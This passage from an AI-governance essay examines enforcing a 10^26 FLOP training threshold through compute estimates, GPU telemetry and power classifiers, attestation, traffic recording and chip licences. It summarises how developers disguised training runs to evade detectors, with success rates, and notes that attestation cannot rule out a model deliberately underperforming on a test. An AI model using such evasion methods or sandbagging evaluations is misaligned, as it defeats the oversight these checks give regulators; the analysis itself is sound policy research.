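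### Is training compute a good enough measure?

This care is worth taking only if the amount of compute used to train a model gives some indication of how dangerous it is. Heim and Koessler make the best case that it does. With more compute, models predict their training data better, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. None of these links is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They prefer it to the alternatives because developers can easily calculate it before training begins, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and developers can't easily reduce it without getting a worse model. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

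Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed compute threshold. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, an older one with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score of any model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She adds that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over another number. The executive order set a lower threshold for biology, and at least one model exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A threshold also treats two models with equal compute as equally risky, even if only one of them has had safety training.

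Her evidence shows that a model's size is a poor guide for comparing models from different years. It is a weaker objection to comparing models from the same year, when the developer with more compute usually does better. Heim and Koessler accept that algorithms improve, but regard this as gradual progress, not evasion. The distinction makes no difference to a scheduler, because a model that needs less compute passes line 5 either way.

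Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in "Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of nearly threefold a year, or a little over fivefold at the fast end. Their data end in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so the present rate could lie outside the range. The consequences for a fixed threshold are easy to work out:

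- At threefold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs 10^26 ÷ 3² = about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.
- At sixfold a year, it needs 10^26 ÷ 6² = about 2.8 × 10^24.

Two years from now, a developer could therefore match the 100,000-H100 run in the same 29 days with about 11,000 H100s if the slower rate holds, or 2,800 if the faster one does, and either run would be well below the threshold.

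Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by using more compute for each answer, for instance by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26. This would be far too expensive for a service with millions of users, but someone who wants help with a single cyberattack may need only a few answers. A rule about training runs does not apply to the compute used to produce those answers.

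A fixed threshold also covers more models as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's 10^25. Many of them will be well behind the most capable models. California reduces the burden by adding a revenue test. Most of its law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Software could check that figure against published accounts, but the test exempts a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing.

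Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to address. A threshold for catching models with a particular ability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, has to fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. It should rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to catch the largest new models in case they have abilities nobody has seen before. A single threshold cannot do both, and the 10^26 rule does not specify which danger it is for.

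Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Both ideas address her criticisms, but they would be hard to automate at the start of a training run. Nobody knows the year's distribution until the year is over, and what a model can do can't be measured until it is trained. Compute remains in use partly because it is the only one of these measures available when a run starts.

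Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for limited use as a first filter that leads to notification and closer examination, and they argue that stricter consequences call for higher thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the developer bears the burden of proof, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. An automated block keeps the presumption of systemic risk but stops the work while the developer argues against it.

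### When a proxy replaces the legal test

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when software treats a screening check as a final decision. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the government divided their annual income from tax records by 26 and compared that average with what they had reported. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose their job, and correctly claim benefits in the second half. Their average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden that amount in every fortnight of unemployment. If they couldn't produce old payslips to disprove it, the system would raise a debt.

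Officials had long used tax data to choose which cases to investigate, and it worked well enough for that. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, average income calculated from that data replaced the investigation, although the law still required debts to be based on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned of the problem in 2014. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

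A legislature could avoid the illegality by making the compute threshold itself the legal test. But a provider estimates operations by multiplying chip-hours by a typical speed, which is an average much like the Australian one. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s for 35 days, but poor software holds the chips to 25% of their peak speed. It performs about 7.5 × 10^25 operations. A provider that assumes the usual 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip will calculate 1.2 × 10^26 and block a lawful run, and the developer will have to prove how slow its own code was. This shifts the burden of proof as the Australian scheme did, though a well-resourced AI company can meet it far more easily than an unemployed person can find old payslips.

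### Leaving the judgement to a person

The strongest reply to all this is that a person can make the judgment for the machine. A human expert examines the developer's plan, applies a standard as vague as "adequate safeguards", and signs an approval. The scheduler only checks the signature, which it can do almost perfectly. This arrangement also fits Kaplow's analysis, because a person applies the standard to a few unusual cases while software applies a simple rule to everything else. The idea is common. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which rely on an authority's approval before training.

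The reply is right about the division of labour, but the hard question now falls to the approver, who must decide whether a model that does not yet exist will be safe enough. The approver has to rely on evaluations of earlier models, and those evaluations have all the weaknesses Heim and Koessler describe. The developer will surely press for approval, because 100,000 idle H100s cost $4.3 million a day at the rental price of $1.80 an hour each that Heim and Koessler assume. If approvers sign nearly everything, their signatures will be worthless, however accurately the scheduler checks them.

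Much therefore depends on who signs. If developers sign for themselves, the rule stops only those who forget to sign, although a false signature would identify whom to prosecute. Private auditors may have more expertise than a government, but the developer seeking approval would usually be paying them. A public agency does not have that conflict of interest and is the best choice for the 10^26 rule, with auditors supplying evidence. It would need enough skilled staff to decide quickly, so that reserved clusters do not sit idle. The scheduler also needs a list of the agencies whose signatures it accepts. If the list includes only American agencies, the scheduler will refuse a French developer's run even if the French government has approved it.

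A developer can change its plan after it has been approved. The scheduler can verify that a run has stayed within the approved number of operations, but not whether the developer has dropped a promised safeguard or added a new source of data halfway through. The approver can limit the risk by approving a quarter of the run at a time and reviewing it before each renewal, but this quadruples the work.

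The threshold is still needed when the rule includes an approval, because line 5 determines who needs one. Requiring approval for every training job would remove the need for a threshold, but the approver would then have to handle every student project in the country.

### Changing the rule

If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by almost 9% a month. Heim and Koessler think regulators should reconsider thresholds at least every couple of months. The law changes more slowly. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament and the member states can veto, but the Act has no formula for changing it automatically. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26, although falling compute requirements would suggest lowering it.

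An early version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and replaced it with an annual report containing recommendations, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Changing who is covered now requires a new statute. If passing one takes a year, the threshold lags by a factor of three at the slower rate of progress and six at the faster one.

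A provider could change the threshold in its scheduler in minutes, and the makers of some proposed chips could do the same for hardware already in use. That speed is useful only if everyone knows who has the authority to order a change. It would be sensible for legislators to set the threshold's purpose and the range within which it may move, and for an agency to set the figure and publish its reasons. Legislators could also write a formula into the law, such as a fixed annual reduction, but it would be only as good as the forecast behind it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities are easier to hide, so a lower threshold is harder to enforce.

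Threshold updates need a separate rule for runs already under way. If the agency lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, a developer that lawfully reached 5 × 10^25 the day before will have its next job refused. Line 5 should therefore use the threshold that applied when the run began. But if later training on the same parameters counts as part of the same run, the run has no natural end. A developer who expected a lower threshold could start a small job early and build on it for years under the old one. The exemption for existing runs would therefore have to expire after a fixed period, perhaps a few months.

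## Can a provider tell what its accelerators are doing?

To apply the 10^26 rule, a scheduler must determine whether a job is training and how many operations it performs. The provider's billing records show which customer reserved which chips, and for how long. Instruments in the data centre measure how much power the servers draw and how much data passes over the network. Each Nvidia chip also has counters for power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and the share of time it is busy, and software can read them every second without slowing the job. The customer's code and data would reveal much more, but providers' own terms largely rule out reading them. Researchers have therefore concentrated on power and the chip counters, which might reveal what kind of work is running without exposing the customer's code or data.

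### Counting the operations

A provider can estimate how much computation a training run used in two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved, called utilisation. Or it can count the operations that the model's structure requires, usually six per parameter for each token, of which about two go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters.

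Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s for 29 days and declares that it trained a model with 500 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

- From the hardware, at 40% utilisation: 100,000 × 2.5 million seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 = about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP
- From the model: 6 × 500 billion × 17 trillion = 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The two figures agree only if the chips ran at about 21% of their peak. They may have, since the developer of the Beam model reported 18 to 21% on newer chips, but half the computing may instead have gone into something the customer did not declare. The provider can calculate the hardware figure without the customer's help but has to guess the utilisation. The model figure doesn't depend on utilisation, but only the developer knows the parameter and token counts. A large gap between the two figures is a good reason to ask questions.

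The chip's utilisation counter records how much of the time the chip was busy, not how much computation it did. A chip can be busy all day at a fifth of its peak speed. Peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion on 8-bit integers and 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Developers often repeat some calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model strictly requires. A rule has to specify whether it limits the operations performed or those the model requires.

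Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies too much for an electricity meter to give a reliable count of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on the same A100. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also mattered, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. The same meter reading could therefore come from declared work that uses a lot of energy per operation, or from declared work that uses less, plus undeclared work.

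Kimpson, Baker and Graham express the work an operator could hide as a share of what the chip could do over the whole period in the declared number format. They calculate an upper limit of 1.16 even if an inspector can confirm that format. The share can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, they hid 0.41. The limit falls to 0.059 if several further conditions hold. One is that the inspector can rerun the declared work knowing the clock speed of the operator's chip, but no method of observing that speed is ready for use.

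This weakness matters most to an outside inspector checking a company that owns its chips. A cloud provider already knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, which limits how much computing the customer could have done. The provider's harder problem is finding out what kind of work the customer ran, and the evidence on that question is better.

### Recognising training

Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports the largest test of chip counters, with 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised what the chip was doing in 421 of the training runs. Their software read nine counters once a second and summarised each 30-second window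 in 166 statistics, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, then learned to label the windows as training or not.

On runs it had not learned from, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training (its false-positive rate). The paper does not make clear whether the last figure refers to whole runs or to 30-second windows, which matters a great deal to a customer whose lawful job lasts weeks.

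In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, patterns in a chip's activity over time distinguished training from inference much better than its activity at a given moment. A momentary reading would not have been enough, because 101 of the 286 inference set-ups they tried on an H100 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. The patterns also held on new hardware. When the researchers left each of nine GPU models in turn out of the data used to build their classifier, it was still more than 99% accurate on the omitted model.

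Each of these runs used at most eight chips in a single server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect such runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to exchange so much data, but nobody has yet shown this. They also tested only Nvidia chips and left out common data-centre work such as data-processing pipelines and services that answer many users at once.

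Another weakness of the counters is that whoever controls the software that reads them can forge the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and sampling the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not learned from. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

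Training was recognizable mainly from the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. The chip briefly draws less current then, apparently because it spends most of that time moving data in and out of memory.

It is unclear how far the 97% applies beyond these recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and their inference recordings covered only a model reading a prompt, not writing an answer. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later tested their two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows, but completely missed one of three training runs that Kimpson had hidden beside inference.

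Putting a probe on every chip in a large cluster would also be a lot of work, and one meter on the building's power supply would be far simpler. In most large training runs, the chips all calculate at the same time and then exchange results, and the power drops during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, though its timing drifts as parts of the cluster slow down or heat up. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked the cycle with a method borrowed from sonar. The method needed only two readings a second over five minutes to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

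These were simulated readings, however, because companies keep measurements from whole data centres secret. The researchers took their simulation of training from published work, but built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real data. Their method also responds to anything with a similar rhythm, and they list several lawful causes, including requests that arrive at regular intervals, large batches of model evaluations, and the chips' own power management. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to help the electricity grid could weaken the signal from real training.

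### When someone is hiding the training

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. Once it had examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time. On unfamiliar families from the first four rounds, it was right 95.2% of the time on average and 59% of the time on the worst family. In the final round, the evader produced two families after studying the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. Without examples of the family being tested, the updated classifier was right 43% of the time on one and 87% on the other.

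The researchers conclude that the defender has the advantage. This is plausible for large runs, because the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of the training they disguised across several chips. But a defender can retrain the classifier only on disguises that someone has discovered, and a new disguise would have to evade it for only the 29 days that the 10^26 run takes.

Gargiulo and Kulp's results were similar. Their classifier recognised at least 99% of training under three unfamiliar disguises. Under a fourth, it recognised between 48 and 88%, which rose to at least 98% after they added a test designed for that disguise. In the simulation of a whole data centre, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a day of continuous observation still detected 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand.

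Hiding a training run also takes the developer more time and compute. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the best disguise in their simulation would need 93% more compute to produce an equally good model, although they measured this on a very small model. If this held at full scale, hiding the 29-day run would add about $116 million to its cost at $1.80 per chip-hour. The extra chip-hours would also appear in the billing records, because disguising the power signal doesn't change those. A customer who claims to be serving users with 100,000 chips should be able to show that those users exist.

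A provider that monitors a customer can generally trust its own counters, because the customer does not control the system that reads them, but a regulator that monitors a company that runs its own data centre has no such assurance. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results would apply in the regulator's case only if the hardware protected the counters from tampering, signed the readings, and verified that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues point out that monitoring firmware with such guarantees does not yet exist. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looks for signs of heavy use in timing and memory behaviour that would remain visible even if neither the chip nor the computer around it were trustworthy. These signs can indicate that a GPU is busy, but they are weaker evidence of what it is doing.

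### Checking work against a declaration

The classifiers described so far learn to recognize training. Kimpson's November study instead used a program that learned to recognize the operator's declared work and flagged everything else. The program learned from recordings of the current in one H200 while the chip processed prompts, generated text or sat idle, and the recordings included no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, whether or not Kimpson had disguised the training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds.

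The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip ran inference for only half an hour of that time and was otherwise idle. The monitor raised none during inference, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

An alarm from this system means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that calculated changes to a model but discarded them all, so the model learned nothing.

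The monitor's reliability depends on the reference recordings. If they leave out one kind of declared work, the monitor will usually raise an alarm whenever the chip does that work, and somebody will notice. If the operator gets training into the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training, and its silence will look the same as when there is nothing to find. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly test the monitor with known training. This approach might suit a data centre that has promised to run only a few named services, but a public cloud could not record every kind of job in advance because its customers can run whatever they like.

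### Training is not a violation

These systems detect training, or work that resembles it, and nearly all training is lawful. The classifiers would apply the label "training" both to a hospital fine-tuning a small model and to a developer training an enormous one without approval. None of them detects how large a run is, whether it has been approved or whether the model is dangerous.

The label is useful when it contradicts what the customer has said. If a customer books 100,000 H100s for 60 days and declares that no training is planned, the provider can accept the declaration and check it with a classifier. If the classifier labels the work as training for hours across thousands of chips, the provider can add up the chip-hours and ask for an approval. A site where some training is allowed is harder to monitor. Kimpson and colleagues note that their power method would also pick up the permitted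 runs, and could not determine which run a signal came from or how large that run was.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. Writing the answers is inference by any technical definition. Suppose the model writes ten answers of equal length and learns only from the best. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token and learning takes six, so the model performs 20 operations writing answers for every 6 it performs learning, which makes more than three quarters of the arithmetic inference.

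Developers can give the two tasks to separate groups of chips. Even if a classifier labeled every chip correctly, the provider might then see a large inference service and a modest training job instead of one very large run. The provider might detect the connection from the updated parameters, which have to be sent regularly from one group to the other, but none of these experiments looked for that traffic. The training runs that Rahman and Tajdari list include no reinforcement learning, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated only training in which all the chips work in step. The published accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect reinforcement learning, which some developers now use on the same scale as pre-training.

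### What attestation could add

Attestation could tell a provider some things that power readings and counters cannot. As in a location check, the verifier sends a random number and the chip signs it with its secret key, which prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The chip also signs a hash of the software it loaded when the job started. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of known programs. Confidential computing adds encryption, so the chip works on the customer's code and data in a protected area that the provider cannot read. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre GPUs since the H100.

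Suppose a rule requires a developer to test, halfway through training, whether its model can help with biological weapons. The developer loads the saved parameters and an approved test program into the protected area. The chip then signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the parameters and the program. The provider learns that this exact model passed this exact test, without seeing either. In the same way, a company could prove that its public service runs the model a regulator approved.

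A signed statement cannot show that the test was good or that the model did not deliberately underperform. A hash shows which program ran, but someone still has to examine that program and decide whether it is acceptable. The hash of a data file proves that the developer used that file but does not reveal what the file contains.

Attestation also covers only the jobs that a developer chooses to attest. A developer could produce valid attestations for a harmless model while training a different model on other machines. A provider could require attestation for every job in its own data centres, but this would not cover the parts of a job that a developer runs with other providers. Cryptographic proofs that a computation took place have much the same limitation. Kimpson and colleagues add that some proofs of inference are easy to pass with a "hollow" model, and that others show that the declared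 work ran but don't rule out other work.

All of this assumes that the key is secret and the chip does what its maker claims. An American provider may trust Nvidia on both points, but a Chinese inspector probably would not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of methods for verifying that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. The survey found that no single method gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

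### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose a check that does not rely on the accelerators. They would place a recording device on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the original data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the data behind them to a separate, secure facility so that the inspector never sees it. The facility confirms that the data matches the hashes and reruns the computation to check that the declared work produces those outputs.

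Random checks can be effective even if they cover a tiny part of the traffic. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, the chance that *k* checks find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, even if there are billions of records.

The design also does not need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters, passive components that divide a beam of light in two, let the operator read everything the device sends to the inspector, so the operator can verify that only hashes leave the building. The device also rewrites the parts of each packet where an operator could hide a message, and evens out the timing of packets, which could also carry one.

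Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. They assume someone physically monitors the site so that no data leaves by another route. They focus on data centres that answer requests from outside customers, and the operator would have to store all that traffic for as long as the inspector might ask about it. Rerunning the work is also a problem, because AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice, and an operator could hide information in the differences.

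A recorder at the edge of the building makes it harder to take a model, or anything the model produces, out unnoticed, but it does not stop anyone from training an unapproved model inside. Recorders on the links between the chips could capture the training itself, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe these separately. In either case, the inspector checks records of past work. Those records could prove that a developer broke the 10^26 rule last month, but a scheduler has to decide near the start of a run, when there is little to record beyond the customer's reservation and description of the job.

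## How could an accelerator be made to refuse a workload?

Suppose the scheduler has applied the 10^26 rule to a new job and found no valid approval. At present, the provider's own software has to keep the chips from running the job. Researchers have proposed building the refusal into the chip so that even its owner could not switch it off. Their designs range from a firmware update that might take a year to hardware that nobody has yet built.

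### Refusal by the provider

Suspending an account or refusing a single job needs no new technology. If the scheduler refuses a job before it starts, the customer loses only time.

Stopping a job midway costs more, because the developer loses whatever the chips have done since it last saved the model's parameters. If the developer saves once an hour, a sudden stop on 100,000 H100s can destroy 100,000 chip-hours of work, worth $180,000 at the rental price used earlier. An hour's notice gives the developer time to save, and the run can perform only another 1.4 × 10^23 operations in that hour, about 0.14% of the threshold, so a provider has little reason to stop a training run without warning. The provider can also cut the job from 100,000 chips to 10,000. The 29-day run would then take about 290 days, and the developer could keep working while it sought approval.

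Some customers rent whole servers and run their own scheduling software on them. The provider can still disconnect those servers from the network or turn off their power, but doing so stops everything running on them.

### Loading only approved models

For deployed models, a provider can keep a list of approved models and refuse to load any other. This is easy when the provider loads the model itself, as it does when it sells access to other companies' models through its own service, because its software can check whether the hash of the model's file is on the list. A list of approved models works better than a list of banned ones, because a trivial change to a banned model gives it a new hash that isn't on the banned list. However, the approved list must include every rounded or fine-tuned version that customers may lawfully use.

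A check that runs when a model is loaded stops only new copies. If the regulator later withdraws approval, copies already in memory keep running until someone restarts them, so the provider has to find and end those jobs or repeat the check at intervals.

Customers who rent machines load their own files without the provider seeing them. A model's developer can retain some control by encrypting the model and releasing the key only to machines whose attestation shows they are running approved software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) describes a stronger version, in which only specified chips can decrypt the model and they run it only with its safeguards in place. Encryption keeps an approved model off unapproved machines, but it does not stop customers from running unencrypted models. To prevent that, the accelerator would have to reject all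 unapproved code, which current accelerators do not do on their own. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the server's main processor.

### An operating licence, step by step

An operating licence would make the chip itself stop. The fastest way to introduce one is through firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip and that normally only the manufacturer can change. A licence would work as follows:

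1. The chip generates a long random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the owner's network.
2. The authority decides whether to renew permission. If it agrees, it uses its secret key to sign a message containing that number and an allowance of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, and checks that the number is the one it sent.
4. If both are correct, the chip adds the allowance to a counter.
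5. The counter falls as the chip works.
6. At zero the chip stops, and it stays stopped until it receives another valid licence.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old message, as in a location check, and also ties each licence to one chip. The authority withdraws permission by not issuing a new licence, so it doesn't have to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides which chips keep running.

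*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. It cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock features of processors they already have. The meter could count operations, energy or data moved to memory, but clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, are easier to track and harder to falsify. Cycles are a rough measure of computing, since a chip may do a lot or a little in each one.

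The signature, the counter and the stop work the same way whether a licensed chip is training a dangerous model or rendering a film. To enforce the 10^26 rule, the authority therefore needs other evidence, such as billing records, classifier results or attestations, to decide whose licences to renew. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest making each renewal conditional on evidence that the chips have been used as promised. The operator would then have a strong reason to supply that evidence, because its cluster would stop without a renewal.

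*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that existing chips could support such licences within a year if they had three fairly common security features. Firmware verification makes the chip reject code that the manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older version that needs no licence. Secure non-volatile memory keeps a record of used licences when the power is off. In this version, each licence identifies one chip and carries a serial number. The chip rejects any serial number it has already accepted, so it does not need to send out a random number.

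### How long should a licence last?

A short licence takes effect quickly when the authority withdraws permission, but it makes the chips depend on frequent contact with the authority. Take the 100,000 H100s from the earlier example, which together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Suppose the authority withdraws permission just after every chip has renewed. The developer can then do this much more work:

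| Length of licence | Operations after permission ends | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.14% |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 24% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 311% |

A seven-day licence could let a developer that had completed four-fifths of the run finish it after losing permission, and a 90-day licence could outlast the entire run.

An hourly licence solves this problem, but the chips then depend on the authority's server staying up. If the server fails for two hours, every chip's licence expires and the chip stops, although nobody has withdrawn permission. In most large training runs the chips work in step, so the run halts as soon as the first chip stops. If the chips renew at different times within the hour, the first licence will expire almost immediately after the server fails, and from then on the idle cluster costs $180,000 an hour.

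A system that stops when it cannot complete its check is fail-closed, and one that carries on is fail-open. A fail-open chip would have kept training through the outage. But an owner who had lost permission could also keep training indefinitely by unplugging the network cable, because the chip receives no new licence in either case. A licence check meant to bind the chip's owner therefore has to fail closed. A provider's scheduler can more safely fail open for a short time, because the customer cannot cut the scheduler's connection to the authority.

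The licence length therefore determines how long lawful work can continue during an outage and how long unlawful work can continue after permission is withdrawn. Renewing early keeps the allowance nearly full, so lawful work can survive a longer outage. If chips hold a day's allowance and top it up every hour, they can survive an outage of about 23 hours, and a developer that loses permission can do at most 3.5% of a threshold-sized run afterwards. For training, this seems a better compromise than a licence lasting an hour or a week. The authority must replace only the allowance each chip has used, because a chip that received a full day's allowance every hour would accumulate more than three weeks' worth in a day.

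Petrie and Aarne note that if a chip's allowance is counted in cycles instead of time, an operator could leave the chip idle and save the allowance for later. A limit on how much allowance a chip can store would help, as would a tamper-resistant clock that makes unused allowance expire.

Longer-lasting licences suit data centres that have no internet connection for security reasons. Somebody has to carry the licences in unless the operator installs a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. A data diode works with licences that use serial numbers, but not with ones that require the chip to send out a random number first.

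A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a scheme, studied at the research organisation RAND, in which chips fall to 1% of their normal performance. At that speed the 100,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but their owner could still save files and look for faults. This would help a company serving a model to the public much less, since most users would receive no answer at 1% of its normal capacity. Chips used for inference could therefore have longer licences. But the same chip can do both training and inference, so the operator would have to commit some chips to inference and the authority would have to check that they were used only for that.

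### Limiting the links between chips

Another approach leaves each chip working but makes it hard to combine thousands of them. If each chip could exchange data at full speed only with others in a fixed group, or pod, large training runs would slow down. Most inference needs far fewer chips at once, so it could continue as before. The owner would not need to keep renewing a licence that could expire during an outage.

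Ansari traces one version of a bandwidth limit to a BIS request for comment, which raised the idea of keeping communication outside an approved pod below 1 gigabyte per second. By comparison, an H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second with its nearest neighbours.

The limit's effect depends heavily on whether it applies to each chip or to a whole pod of chips. Suppose a developer divides a training run among pods of 256 chips, and each pod has its own copy of a trillion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, each pod has to send 2,000 gigabytes whenever the copies exchange their updates. The transfer takes about 8 seconds if the limit applies to each chip, because the 256 chips can share it, and 33 minutes if the limit applies to the pod. Either delay would severely slow ordinary training, in which the exchange happens about once a second.

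But developers can exchange updates less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that communicated 500 times less often in experiments with small models. If it worked as well at this scale, the exchange would happen about every 500 seconds. The limit of 1 gigabyte per second for each chip would then add less than 2% to the training time, while the same limit for a whole pod would still make training about five times slower. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training but still permit other large scientific computing. Such a limit also inconveniences lawful users, because they have to replace broken chips. O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of chips in a pod as an open question.

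### Thousands of small off-switches

A licence check in firmware gives an attacker with physical access a single place to attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each generate a random number, verify a licence and keep an allowance. Each would also perform a simple task that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right according to the first digit of its address. When a block's allowance reached zero, it would stop doing its task, and the chip's calculations would go wrong.

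To bypass Petrie's design, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas an attacker usually needs to find only one gap in a system's security. The blocks contain the authority's public key, which can verify licences but cannot create them, so they hold no secret worth stealing. Turning off the power does not help the attacker, because the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

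The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors:

- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

Producing the licences would be a bigger job than one would expect from the chip area, because each block needs its own licence. With 1,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, the authority would have to sign 100 million licences at every renewal. That is about 28,000 a second if the chips renew hourly, or 165 if they renew weekly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a failed connection or to deliver licences by satellite or on a storage device.

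The main difficulty is getting the blocks into the chip. Only a company such as Nvidia can add them, they may complicate an already very dense layout, and a flaw in them could disable chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. Engineers could fix faulty firmware after manufacture, but not a faulty circuit. The blocks also provide only an on-off switch. Petrie suggests that later versions might permit only particular models or workloads, but gives no design for this.

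### One guarded processor

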